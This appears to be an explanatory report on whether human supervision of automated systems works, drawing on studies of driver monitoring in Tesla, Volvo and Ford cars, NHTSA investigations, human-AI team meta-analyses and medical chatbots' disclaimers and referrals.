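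If people can't reliably oversee algorithms, policies that require them to do so give officials and the public a false sense of security, and governments adopt faulty algorithms that they should have fixed or rejected. Green's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a decision is useless. If it does change decisions, a judge's discretion is weak protection, because people often defer to automated advice without realising it.

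The policies also shift blame to the people with the least power over the system. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies blamed the human operators, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies bear more responsibility, because their decisions put the system into use.

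The claim about blame is the hardest to answer, because even a competent overseer gives managers and vendors someone to blame for a bad system. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is more open to doubt. Much of Green's evidence comes from risk prediction and face matching, where the overseer often can't look up the right answer. A judge who departs from a risk score may also be weighing something the score doesn't include, so the departure is not necessarily a mistake. Green cites a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many errors made by an algorithm that helps them decide which families to investigate.

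Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than simply removing the human overseer. An agency would have to justify an algorithm before using it, first by explaining in writing why the algorithm is reliable enough and why the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgement. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned. If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency would have to show through experiments that people can do it, ideally testing laypeople first and then the professionals who will use the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. After launch, the agency would also monitor those professionals.

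Public approval suits a government agency better than a company selling an app. But a regulator could still apply the first stage to commercial products. If a company relies on customers to supervise its product, the regulator could ask for evidence that customers can do so.

### When do people add value?

To find out whether a person improves on an AI system, researchers need to measure the person, the system and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experimental studies. They compared experiments that used different scales by expressing the differences between groups in standard deviations, a measure called Hedges' *g*. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). In a hypothetical case of this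 pattern, a person is right 90% of the time, the AI 98%, and the two together 95%, so the AI would be more accurate without the person.

Combining people with AI brought gains when the people were better at the task and losses when the AI was better, a difference the average hides. This fits Bainbridge's argument and suggests that a supervision requirement that helps when a product is new may do harm once the product has improved.

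*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the same researchers' self-updating version of the analysis, and it covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. It includes 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier study. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests giving people the parts they do best instead of asking them to repeat the AI's work.

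People also gained more from AI that explained its output. This finding and Green's evidence on explanations can both be true, although they seem to conflict. An explanation that makes people accept more of the AI's answers will improve their results if the AI is better than they are, but they will also accept more of its mistakes.

The new figures warrant caution because the results vary widely between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons include the AI working alone. The findings on explanations and divided tasks are exploratory. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage.

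Neither analysis directly measures how many errors a supervisor catches, because both cover many kinds of joint work. Average performance is also a poor measure of how serious the errors are. A supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents a rare disaster may be well worth having. This is the best reason to keep a person involved even when the AI is better on average, provided the person can recognise the disaster coming. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, adds that variation in human performance is an indispensable asset that most of designers' solutions depend on, though designers tend to treat it as a liability. People can improvise in situations the designers didn't expect, but experiments with a fixed set of questions may give them little chance to do so.

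### What a supervisor needs

Effective supervision depends on time, independent information, skill, authority and feedback.

The supervisor needs enough time to understand the situation before acting. Bainbridge argued that an automatic system has to respond to failures that develop within seconds, and that nobody should build a plant where such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The FDA applies similar reasoning when it refuses to exempt software for urgent medical decisions. People who review finished outputs also need a manageable workload, since requiring a doctor to review every recommendation achieves little if the doctor has ten seconds for each one.

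Independent information gives the supervisor something to compare the output with. A court database can show whether a case exists, but the chatbot that supplied the citation may repeat its mistake if asked. Having people make their own preliminary decision before they see the system's recommendation can also help, and Green considers this approach promising.

Supervisors learn to recognise a wrong output by doing the work themselves and seeing how it turns out. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if manual control was impractical. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice with real faults.

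Authority means being able to reject the system's output. American judges have this power over risk scores and often use it badly, so authority is not enough. But without it, a person who spots an error can't correct it. Some agencies require a written reason and a manager's approval for every override. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the system the easier choice.

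Supervisors learn from feedback which of their decisions were right. Drivers often find out within seconds, while a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned to court. An organisation can provide feedback by planting known errors among the outputs and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Bainbridge warned against making the automatic system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting errors avoids some of this loss of trust if reviewers know about the practice. The organisation has to remove any planted errors they miss before the work reaches a patient or client.

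## Do drivers keep watching the road?

Drivers tend to watch the road less as they get used to a Level 2 system, even in cars that monitor them. Monitored drivers change their behavior, but mostly by learning to satisfy the sensor. Until 2024 Tesla relied mainly on a sensor that measured force on the steering wheel, which drivers could apply without looking at the road. The company has since switched to cabin cameras, which come closer to measuring attention, but it has also relaxed its reminders for American drivers.

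### What the sensors can detect

Carmakers use three kinds of sensor to judge whether a driver is attending to the road.

| Sensor | What it measures | What the car can infer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Turning force on the wheel | Someone is moving the wheel | A hand resting still, a knee doing the work, where the driver is looking |
| Touch | Contact with the wheel | A hand is on the wheel | Where the driver is looking |
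| Cabin camera | Position of the head and eyes | The driver is facing the road | Eyes behind sunglasses or in the dark, whether the driver has noticed a hazard |

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. A car can only infer attention from behaviour, and an inattentive driver can find some way to pass each sensor's check.

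Reminders usually start mild, because an immediate loud alarm would annoy drivers and might startle them into swerving. But a driver who isn't looking at the screen won't see a silent message, so later reminders add sound and, in some cars, vibration.

In a 2020 Tesla Model 3, Autopilot's warnings began silently, with a small picture of grey hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. Within 15 seconds the hands turned red, the light flashed faster and the car sounded a tone, soon followed by two more. If the driver still did nothing, a large red warning filled the centre of the display, a continuous tone sounded, and the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The car sometimes skipped stages, depending on the road and the driver's behaviour.

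### How drivers learned the timing

Researchers at IIHS and the AgeLab, a transport research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have lent people cars with Level 2 systems and filmed them driving for a month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes an early study that included ten drivers of a Volvo S90. IIHS later found errors in the video coding, and the researchers recalculated the results. In the corrected results, drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

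A larger study, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), followed 29 people driving a 2017 Volvo S90 for a month. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted, although the system required them to keep their hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The two earlier groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The last group, which had both updates, did not, but it was already distracted more than 30% of the time.

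The 30% figure covers only some of the 29 drivers. It also doesn't show that the updates made things worse, because the researchers had begun recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways and said they could not attribute the differences between groups to the software. Pilot Assist may not have caused all the extra distraction compared with unassisted driving, since some drivers may have switched it on because they already wanted to eat or use their phones.

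In the Tesla study, which looked more closely at the reminders, Mueller and colleagues gave 14 people a 2020 Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before, and each received about an hour and a half of training. Autopilot monitored drivers through steering torque and did not yet use the car's cabin camera for this. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. All but 72 alerts stopped at the silent first stage.

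| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Alerts that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Initial reminders became 26% more frequent over the month, while escalated alerts became 64% less frequent. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car escalated its alerts. They took about 2.6 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel after a reminder, and this barely changed, but by the fourth week they took their hands off again about a second sooner. Around each initial reminder, they also spent more of the time with no hands on the wheel (up 33 percentage points), looking away from the road (up nine) and doing things unrelated to driving (up nine).

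In the first week, most reminders went to drivers who were touching the wheel but not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. By the fourth week, most went to drivers with no hands on the wheel. The total number of reminders rose by about a quarter over that time, so the number that went to drivers with their hands off the wheel must have risen much more.

The reminders also distracted drivers. They looked at the road or mirrors for 77% of the ten seconds before an initial reminder, but only 56% of the time it was showing, because they looked at the screen instead. They could then dismiss the message without checking the traffic ahead, by nudging the wheel or turning one of its scroll dials. In 3% of alerts, they moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

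### Could stronger safeguards work?

Mueller and colleagues find the results partly encouraging because drivers adapt to what the car enforces. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and the worst offender began responding to the alarms sooner. The researchers conclude that robust safeguards could teach safer habits. They suggest starting the reminders earlier, escalating them faster, and taking account of how often a driver has already ignored them on the same trip, but say these ideas need testing.

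Earlier reminders would leave drivers less time to look away, but drivers could learn the new timing too. What drivers have to do to stop the reminder matters more. They will nudge the wheel if that is enough, but if they have to look at the road, the easiest way to stop the reminder is also roughly the supervision they are supposed to provide. IIHS adds that long lapses of attention are more dangerous than short ones, so replacing a few long lapses with many short ones might reduce risk, but at some point the lapses become so frequent that the attention between them does little good.

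The evidence on lockouts is thin, because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 and three others for the rest. Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on afterwards, in two cases within two seconds, so they may not have understood what had happened. The video showed the driver's hands in nine of the lockouts, and in eight of those a hand was on the wheel when the alerts began. It is hard to excuse the drivers for then ignoring a series of increasingly loud warnings, but the alerts might never have started if the car had used a touch sensor.

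The study also had no comparison group without reminders, covered only the seconds around each alert, and could not determine where drivers were looking in about a third of the initial reminders. It is convincing evidence that people learn to manage a torque sensor, but it cannot be used to estimate how many crashes this causes or prevents.

### What the crash records add

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 for EA22002, its investigation of Autopilot. In each, someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sets aside 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, or Autopilot had nothing to do with the crash. The largest remaining category was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.

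NHTSA studied 143 of these frontal crashes in detail, and for 109 of them it could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of those 109 crashes (54%), and for at least ten seconds in 19. At 65 mph a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds, which is usually enough to brake or change lanes. Yet in a sample of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

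NHTSA also concluded that these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement. In one example, a Model Y traveling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. The driver died, and NHTSA found that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the truck.

Like other crash records, these leave out every hazard that a driver noticed in time. They also lack a comparison with people driving unaided, who sometimes hit things that they too could have seen for five seconds. The findings are much stronger evidence about Tesla's monitoring, which was supposed to identify inattentive drivers. Drivers who passed its check were crashing in ways that attention would have prevented.

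In another 111 crashes, the driver seemed to have turned off the automatic steering without realising it, while cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA examined 55 of these in detail, and 43 of the cars crashed within five seconds. Autopilot's design made this mistake easier, because the driver had to turn the wheel a little to stop the reminders, but turning it harder switched off the automatic steering. NHTSA tested rival systems that let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves, and it warned that Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

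### A recall that reached nearly every car

Tesla's recall of December 2023, numbered 23V838, covered about two million American cars. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that the company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

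- Larger warnings, which on the Model 3 and Model Y also moved closer to the driver's line of sight.
- Stricter attention checks when a car off the highway approached traffic lights or other traffic controls.
- Closer monitoring just after the driver switched Autopilot on.
- A one-week suspension for drivers whom the car had locked out three or five times, depending on whether it had a usable cabin camera.
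- An optional setting that let drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. With this setting on, accidental steering turned off cruise control as well, so the car slowed noticeably.

Four months later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. It had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five cases of accidental steering. Its testers covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. The setting meant to prevent confusion about accidental steering was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the new checks that followed activation.

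The update may have prevented many other crashes, so these twenty do not prove that it failed. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to know how far the updated cars had driven, and it asked Tesla for that figure. The test with the camera covered is more troubling, because drivers who want to avoid monitoring are the most likely to cover the camera.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that by January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or almost 99%. It doesn't show whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened the query, gives the agency's reasons for doubting the remedy but no verdict on it. Digital Trends' timeline, which runs past October 2026, lists no outcome.

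### Cameras and fewer reminders

The evidence so far is about Autopilot, and mostly about its torque sensor. FSD now relies on a cabin camera, which should remove the easiest way to cheat, because a driver who is visibly looking at a phone can no longer avoid reminders by nudging the wheel. Attentive drivers should also no longer get reminders just because their hands are too still.

Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, camera monitoring does not activate if something covers the lens, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway, with two children in the car. Some owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads, and an American congressman has cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers. Such videos show that the monitoring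 can fail but don't measure how often it does.

Tesla has meanwhile reduced what it asks of American drivers. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, citing the electric-vehicle site Electrek, reports that they have been allowed to take their hands off the wheel at any speed since Tesla switched to cameras. In 2025 Tesla's manuals still included an instruction to keep hands on the wheel, and Topka asked the company whether it stood by this. She also objected that suggesting FSD to drowsy drivers encourages them to use it when they may be unable to supervise it. She noted a statement that updates were trending towards fewer "nags".

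There is a reasonable argument for fewer reminders. In the Model 3 study, half of the initial reminders went to people who already had a hand on the wheel, and the reminders drew their eyes to the screen. If a camera can confirm that a driver is watching the road, also asking the driver to nudge the wheel achieves little and may do some harm.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders in November 2025 that the company would effectively allow drivers to text within a month or two. When a customer asked about it in December, he posted that it was possible "depending on context of surrounding traffic". Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every American state, and a driver reading a message is not watching the road, however good the camera is. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the post.

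### The Fairfield crash

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. They were attending an earlier fatal crash, and colleagues had marked the closure with cones, flares and flashing lights. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026) reports that the 22-year-old driver told the California Highway Patrol he had been asleep and FSD was driving.

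Investigators have not independently confirmed that FSD was on, and the driver has a reason to blame the car. They may be able to determine whether it was on from the car's data logs. The highway patrol has not released the model or software version, so we don't know what kind of monitoring the car had. If the driver's account is accurate, the software failed to stop for a marked closure, and the monitoring failed to wake him or stop the car in time. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 because of crashes into emergency vehicles at scenes like this one.

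### Attentive drivers can run out of time

Even a driver who never looks away may be unable to correct some of the car's errors. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD cars that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The agency is examining whether sudden manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", and whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond.

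In some of these cases, the car stopped at the red light and then moved off before the light changed. A driver who has just watched the car stop correctly has little reason to expect this, and may have only a second or two to brake before the car is in the intersection. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable software fault rather than a series of careless drivers. Tesla has since taken action there.

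Most of the 58 reports are complaints from drivers, who may be mistaken about what happened or want to avoid blame. The count has since risen to 62, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026). Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Those warnings answer the charge that it misled drivers about their duties, but they don't help a driver who had no time to intervene.

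NHTSA is also investigating how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust. FSD uses only cameras, and Tesla added software meant to detect when they can no longer see the road and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before the collision. In Tesla's responses, the agency found further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

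A driver can see fog and glare without an alert, and should watch more closely when they appear. But the driver can't see when the software has lost track of the car in front. The Tesla seems to be working properly until it fails to brake, so the driver has to either brake early in case it won't, or wait and risk having too little time.

### Ford's hands-free system

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways that Ford has mapped, as long as they keep their eyes on the road. A camera behind the steering wheel tracks their eyes, and the car alerts them if they look away. The torque studies seemed to show that this kind of monitoring was needed, but drivers may still not understand what the car is doing.

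Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, describes a trial that Ford ran before the launch, using General Motors' similar Super Cruise system as a benchmark. When the system disengaged, 80% of participants missed critical warning cues, and a quarter thought the car could keep steering itself if the lane markings disappeared. In Ford's 2019 studies, more than half of participants pressed the wrong controls or wrongly believed that the system would correct any drift out of the lane. A camera might not have revealed these errors, because a person can look straight ahead and still be wrong about whether the car is steering.

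Ford redesigned the displays and reworded the alerts before it released the full system in 2021. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reports that, according to Ford, neither its research nor customer comments have shown any confusion since. Ford has nonetheless reported 32 crashes, three of them fatal, in which it suspected its automated driving technology was on. NHTSA began investigating after two fatal crashes in 2024 in which cars using BlueCruise hit stopped vehicles.

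Above 62 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control is designed to ignore stationary objects so that it doesn't brake for bridges and road signs. Automatic emergency braking may still activate, but not always in time. Ford told regulators that its safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse. Even if both claims are true, the design could still be poor, because it relies on the driver to spot a stopped car at high speed. Drivers rarely need to do this and have little time when they do, and people supervise worst under those conditions.

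### Europe's conditions

European authorities have made Tesla accept stricter conditions before selling FSD than it faces in the United States, where nobody has to approve driver-assistance software in advance. In Europe, an authority tests each update and can refuse it. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, gave the first approval in April 2026 after a year and a half of tests on a track and on public roads. CBS News' *Tesla owners approved to use self-driving features in Netherlands* reports that the RDW said such a car "is not self-driving" and that the driver must always maintain control.

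The conditions have since become stricter. The RDW has approved an update that warns drivers earlier and requires them to keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h where such speeds are legal. A driver who gets distracted during a manoeuvre receives a full violation. Tesla has renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after Germany's transport ministry called the old name misleading. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that drivers could previously set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and that Tesla agreed with Germany to cap this at 10%. inSüdthüringen's *«Assisted Driving»* reports that Germany's support also depends on drivers remaining "100 percent" responsible.

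The European Commission's committee of national vehicle experts may vote on EU-wide approval of the system on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that the 12 countries already allowing the system have 28.6% of the population. Adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4%, still short of both thresholds. France has decided to vote yes after road tests and changes that Tesla made at its request, according to AutoSpies' *BREAKING! France Flips To Yes* (2026), a car blog's account of the transport minister's announcement. If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, as would the national approvals based on it.

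There is not yet much evidence from Europe about supervision. The Dutch authorities said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with the software "without any relevant incidents", but it is unclear what counts as relevant. Ordinary drivers typically cover many times that distance between fatal crashes. Xinhua's *The Netherlands becomes 1st European country approving Tesla's self-driving system* (2026) reports that the RDW says the American and European versions are not directly comparable, so a lower crash rate in Europe would not prove that stricter monitoring was the reason.

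Xinhua also quotes Marieke Martens, who studies automated vehicles at Eindhoven University of Technology. She expects such systems to prevent some human errors but introduce new errors that people will have to correct, which "adds an extra task to driving".

### Do supervised cars crash less?

Drivers who pay less attention could still be safer if the software prevents more crashes than their inattention causes. Ford argues that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving when people pay attention. Tesla publishes crash rates with and without Autopilot, and has long used them to argue that its cars crash less often when the system is on. It usually gives these rates as miles driven per crash that sets off an airbag or a similar device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. This is a reasonable measure of serious crashes, but it makes the choice of comparison very important.

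NHTSA found that airbags go off in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States. If someone counts only a car's airbag crashes and compares them with all police-reported crashes, a car that crashes as often as average will appear more than five times as safe. NHTSA also found that Tesla does not learn of every crash with Autopilot on, even severe ones, because the car needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to report them.

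Comparing Teslas with Autopilot on and off avoids some of these problems, but people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which are the safest roads per mile. Suppose that cars crash 0.2 times per million miles on highways and once per million miles elsewhere, and that Autopilot makes no difference to either rate. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on highways, the crash rate with Autopilot on will be 0.28 per million miles. If only 40% of the other miles are on highways, the rate with Autopilot off will be 0.68. The difference in roads alone will make Autopilot look more than twice as safe.

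Ford's claim has a similar weakness. Ford cites more than half a billion miles of BlueCruise driving, all of it on highways that suit the system. Dividing Ford's 32 reported crashes by those miles would not give a crash rate for BlueCruise, because the count covers all of Ford's automated driving technology, including simpler features that were on sale before BlueCruise.

Insurance claims don't depend on carmakers' own counts. In 2020 IIHS said that adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, might have safety benefits, but that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed similar benefits from adding automatic steering. Today's systems are far more capable, so that finding may be out of date. Newer public evidence is hard to interpret. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe three more fatal crashes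 in which Tesla's software was reportedly on, and question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

Even a fair crash rate would reflect both how well the software drives and how well people supervise it. In its query into the recall, NHTSA requested data that could help separate the two, including the weekly mileage of cars with and without the stricter monitoring and counts of warnings, strikes and suspensions. If similar cars on similar roads crashed less after the update, that would be good evidence that better monitoring makes supervision more effective. The comparison would need to account for other Tesla updates that changed how the cars drove, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads.

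## Do people see a doctor when a chatbot tells them to?

Many people see a doctor after asking a chatbot about their health, but no published study appears to have measured whether the chatbot's message is the reason they go. Unlike a car with a cabin camera, a chatbot usually can't check whether its user complies.

Medical researchers usually reserve the term "medical disclaimer" for a statement of limits, such as "I am an AI, not a doctor", and call advice to see someone a referral, although both are disclaimers in the broad sense. A statement of limits leaves the user to work out what to do next. A referral such as "See your GP this week, and go to an emergency department if the pain spreads to your arm" specifies whom to see, how soon, and what should change the plan. The user can act on the advice about the GP, and a researcher can later ask whether they did.

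### The decline of the medical disclaimer

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted medical disclaimers in the answers of models released between 2022 and 2025. They compiled 500 questions from common internet searches, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. They also collected 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, and asked the models that accept images what each image meant. Every model received each question or image three times.

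The researchers looked for disclaimers by searching the answers for phrases such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" and reviewing them by hand. They did not count advice to consult a doctor, because it does not describe the model's limitations.

On the written questions, the average share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the mix of models changed from year to year, which could explain some of the fall. But the share also fell within each of the four companies that had models from more than one year.

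| Company | Earliest model tested | Answers with a disclaimer | 2025 model | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | 26.3% | GPT-4.5 | 0% |
| xAI | Grok Beta (2023) | 6% | Grok 3 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.1% |

Even GPT-3.5 Turbo left the medical disclaimer out of nearly three answers in four. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies stop issuing medical disclaimers* (2025) therefore overstates how common disclaimers were when it describes the end of a "once-standard practice".

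The models included disclaimers less often on the most dangerous topics. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment and 12.6% of those about mental health, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medication safety. The gap was most extreme for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental health answers but only 0.3% of its medication answers, even though a bad drug combination can kill. Sharma and colleagues suggest that companies may have focused on emotionally sensitive subjects and underestimated the risk of a wrong answer about a drug or a test.

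The figures for images are harder to trust. The researchers report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but also that Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, attached a disclaimer to 69% of chest X-rays and more than a quarter of the other images. Counting the four models and the three kinds of image equally gives about 10% for 2025, so the rate roughly halved, a much smaller fall than the published average implies.

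The researchers also sent their questions through the interfaces that software developers use, so their test could not detect a permanent notice that patients might see in the app.

### Most answers still contain a referral

Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, got a very different result by also counting referrals. The study used 227 questions that real patients had sent to doctors on online consultation sites. A physician and a psychologist sorted them by urgency. They judged that 77 patients could start with online advice, 110 needed an ordinary appointment, and 40 needed timely or urgent care in person.

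Four models answered every question in July 2025, producing 908 answers. GPT-4o then scored each answer on a five-point scale: no disclaimer, a general disclaimer, a conditional referral ("if it gets worse, see a doctor"), an explicit referral, and an urgent referral. In 97% of the answers, the model advised the patient to consult a professional, at least under some conditions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 gave an explicit or urgent referral in 88% to 89% of their answers, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 74%.

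Both studies tested Grok 3. It gave no medical disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' study, but it gave explicit or urgent referrals in 89% of its answers in Reis's study. The counting rules probably explain most of this difference. Sharma and colleagues did not count referrals as disclaimers, while Reis scored each answer by its strongest message, so an answer with both a disclaimer and a referral counted only as a referral. Reis also used only questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone in person, and discarded 773 of 1,000 sampled questions. The remaining patients were especially likely to need a referral. Chatbots could therefore still refer most patients to a doctor even if they have nearly stopped saying that they are not doctors themselves.

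All four models gave stronger referrals to patients with more urgent problems. Only four of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions lacked an explicit or urgent referral. But the models were worse at conveying how soon to go, and they erred in different directions. GPT-4o gave 23 urgent referrals, two of them to low-urgency patients, so at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency patients did not get one. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 87, so at least 47 went to people who the human raters thought could wait. GPT-4o, Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 gave most low-urgency patients an explicit referral, although the raters thought online advice was enough to start with.

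These counts are approximate because GPT-4o scored all the answers, including its own, and for some models its scores matched doctors' scores only moderately well. The study did not check whether the medical advice was correct.

### How many users see a professional?

In early 2026, KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults. About 29% had used AI for advice on their physical health in the past year, and 16% for their mental health. Of those who asked about their physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, while 42% of those who asked about their mental health said they followed up with a mental health professional.

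Young adults followed up less often. About 36% of people aged 18 to 29 had used AI for physical health advice, and more than half of those users (21% of the age group) did not see anyone afterwards.

A larger survey gives a more reassuring figure. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports on 5,660 adults whom Gallup surveyed in late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 84% still saw a health care provider, but 14% said the AI's information or advice had led them to skip a visit they would otherwise have made.

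The 84% and KFF's 58% probably measure different things. KFF asked whether people followed up after consulting the AI. In the Gallup survey, 56% said one reason they used AI was to do research after seeing a doctor, so some of the 84% may have seen the doctor before using the chatbot.

West Health estimates that the 14% represents about 14 million Americans. This is hard to reconcile with its estimate that 66 million adults have used AI for health, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million.

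Neither survey reports whether the chatbot had recommended a visit, so neither shows how many people followed a referral. Skipping a visit can also be the right decision. About 59% of the recent users in the Gallup survey had asked about nutrition or exercise, and many such questions need no doctor. A person who correctly learns that a rash will clear up on its own saves time and money. To know whether chatbots keep people from care they need, researchers would have to find out what was wrong with the people who stayed home.

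Many users had trouble getting care. About one in five of the AI users KFF surveyed said a major reason for asking a chatbot was being unable to afford a provider, and a similar share had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave lack of a provider or appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. In the Gallup survey, 32% of users earning less than $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

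People also faced obstacles other than money and appointments. Of the recent users in the Gallup survey, 42% wanted help outside business hours, 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider, and 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person. A referral does little to solve these problems unless it names a service that the user can reach, afford and feel comfortable using.

### Do users notice a wrong answer?

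People who could recognise bad medical advice would have less need of a referral, because they could seek help when an answer looked wrong. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can recognise it. The researchers took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early language model, also answer them. Four physicians judged 56% of the AI's answers to be of high accuracy and 44% of low accuracy. The researchers then ran three experiments with 100 people in each, using 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers by doctors.

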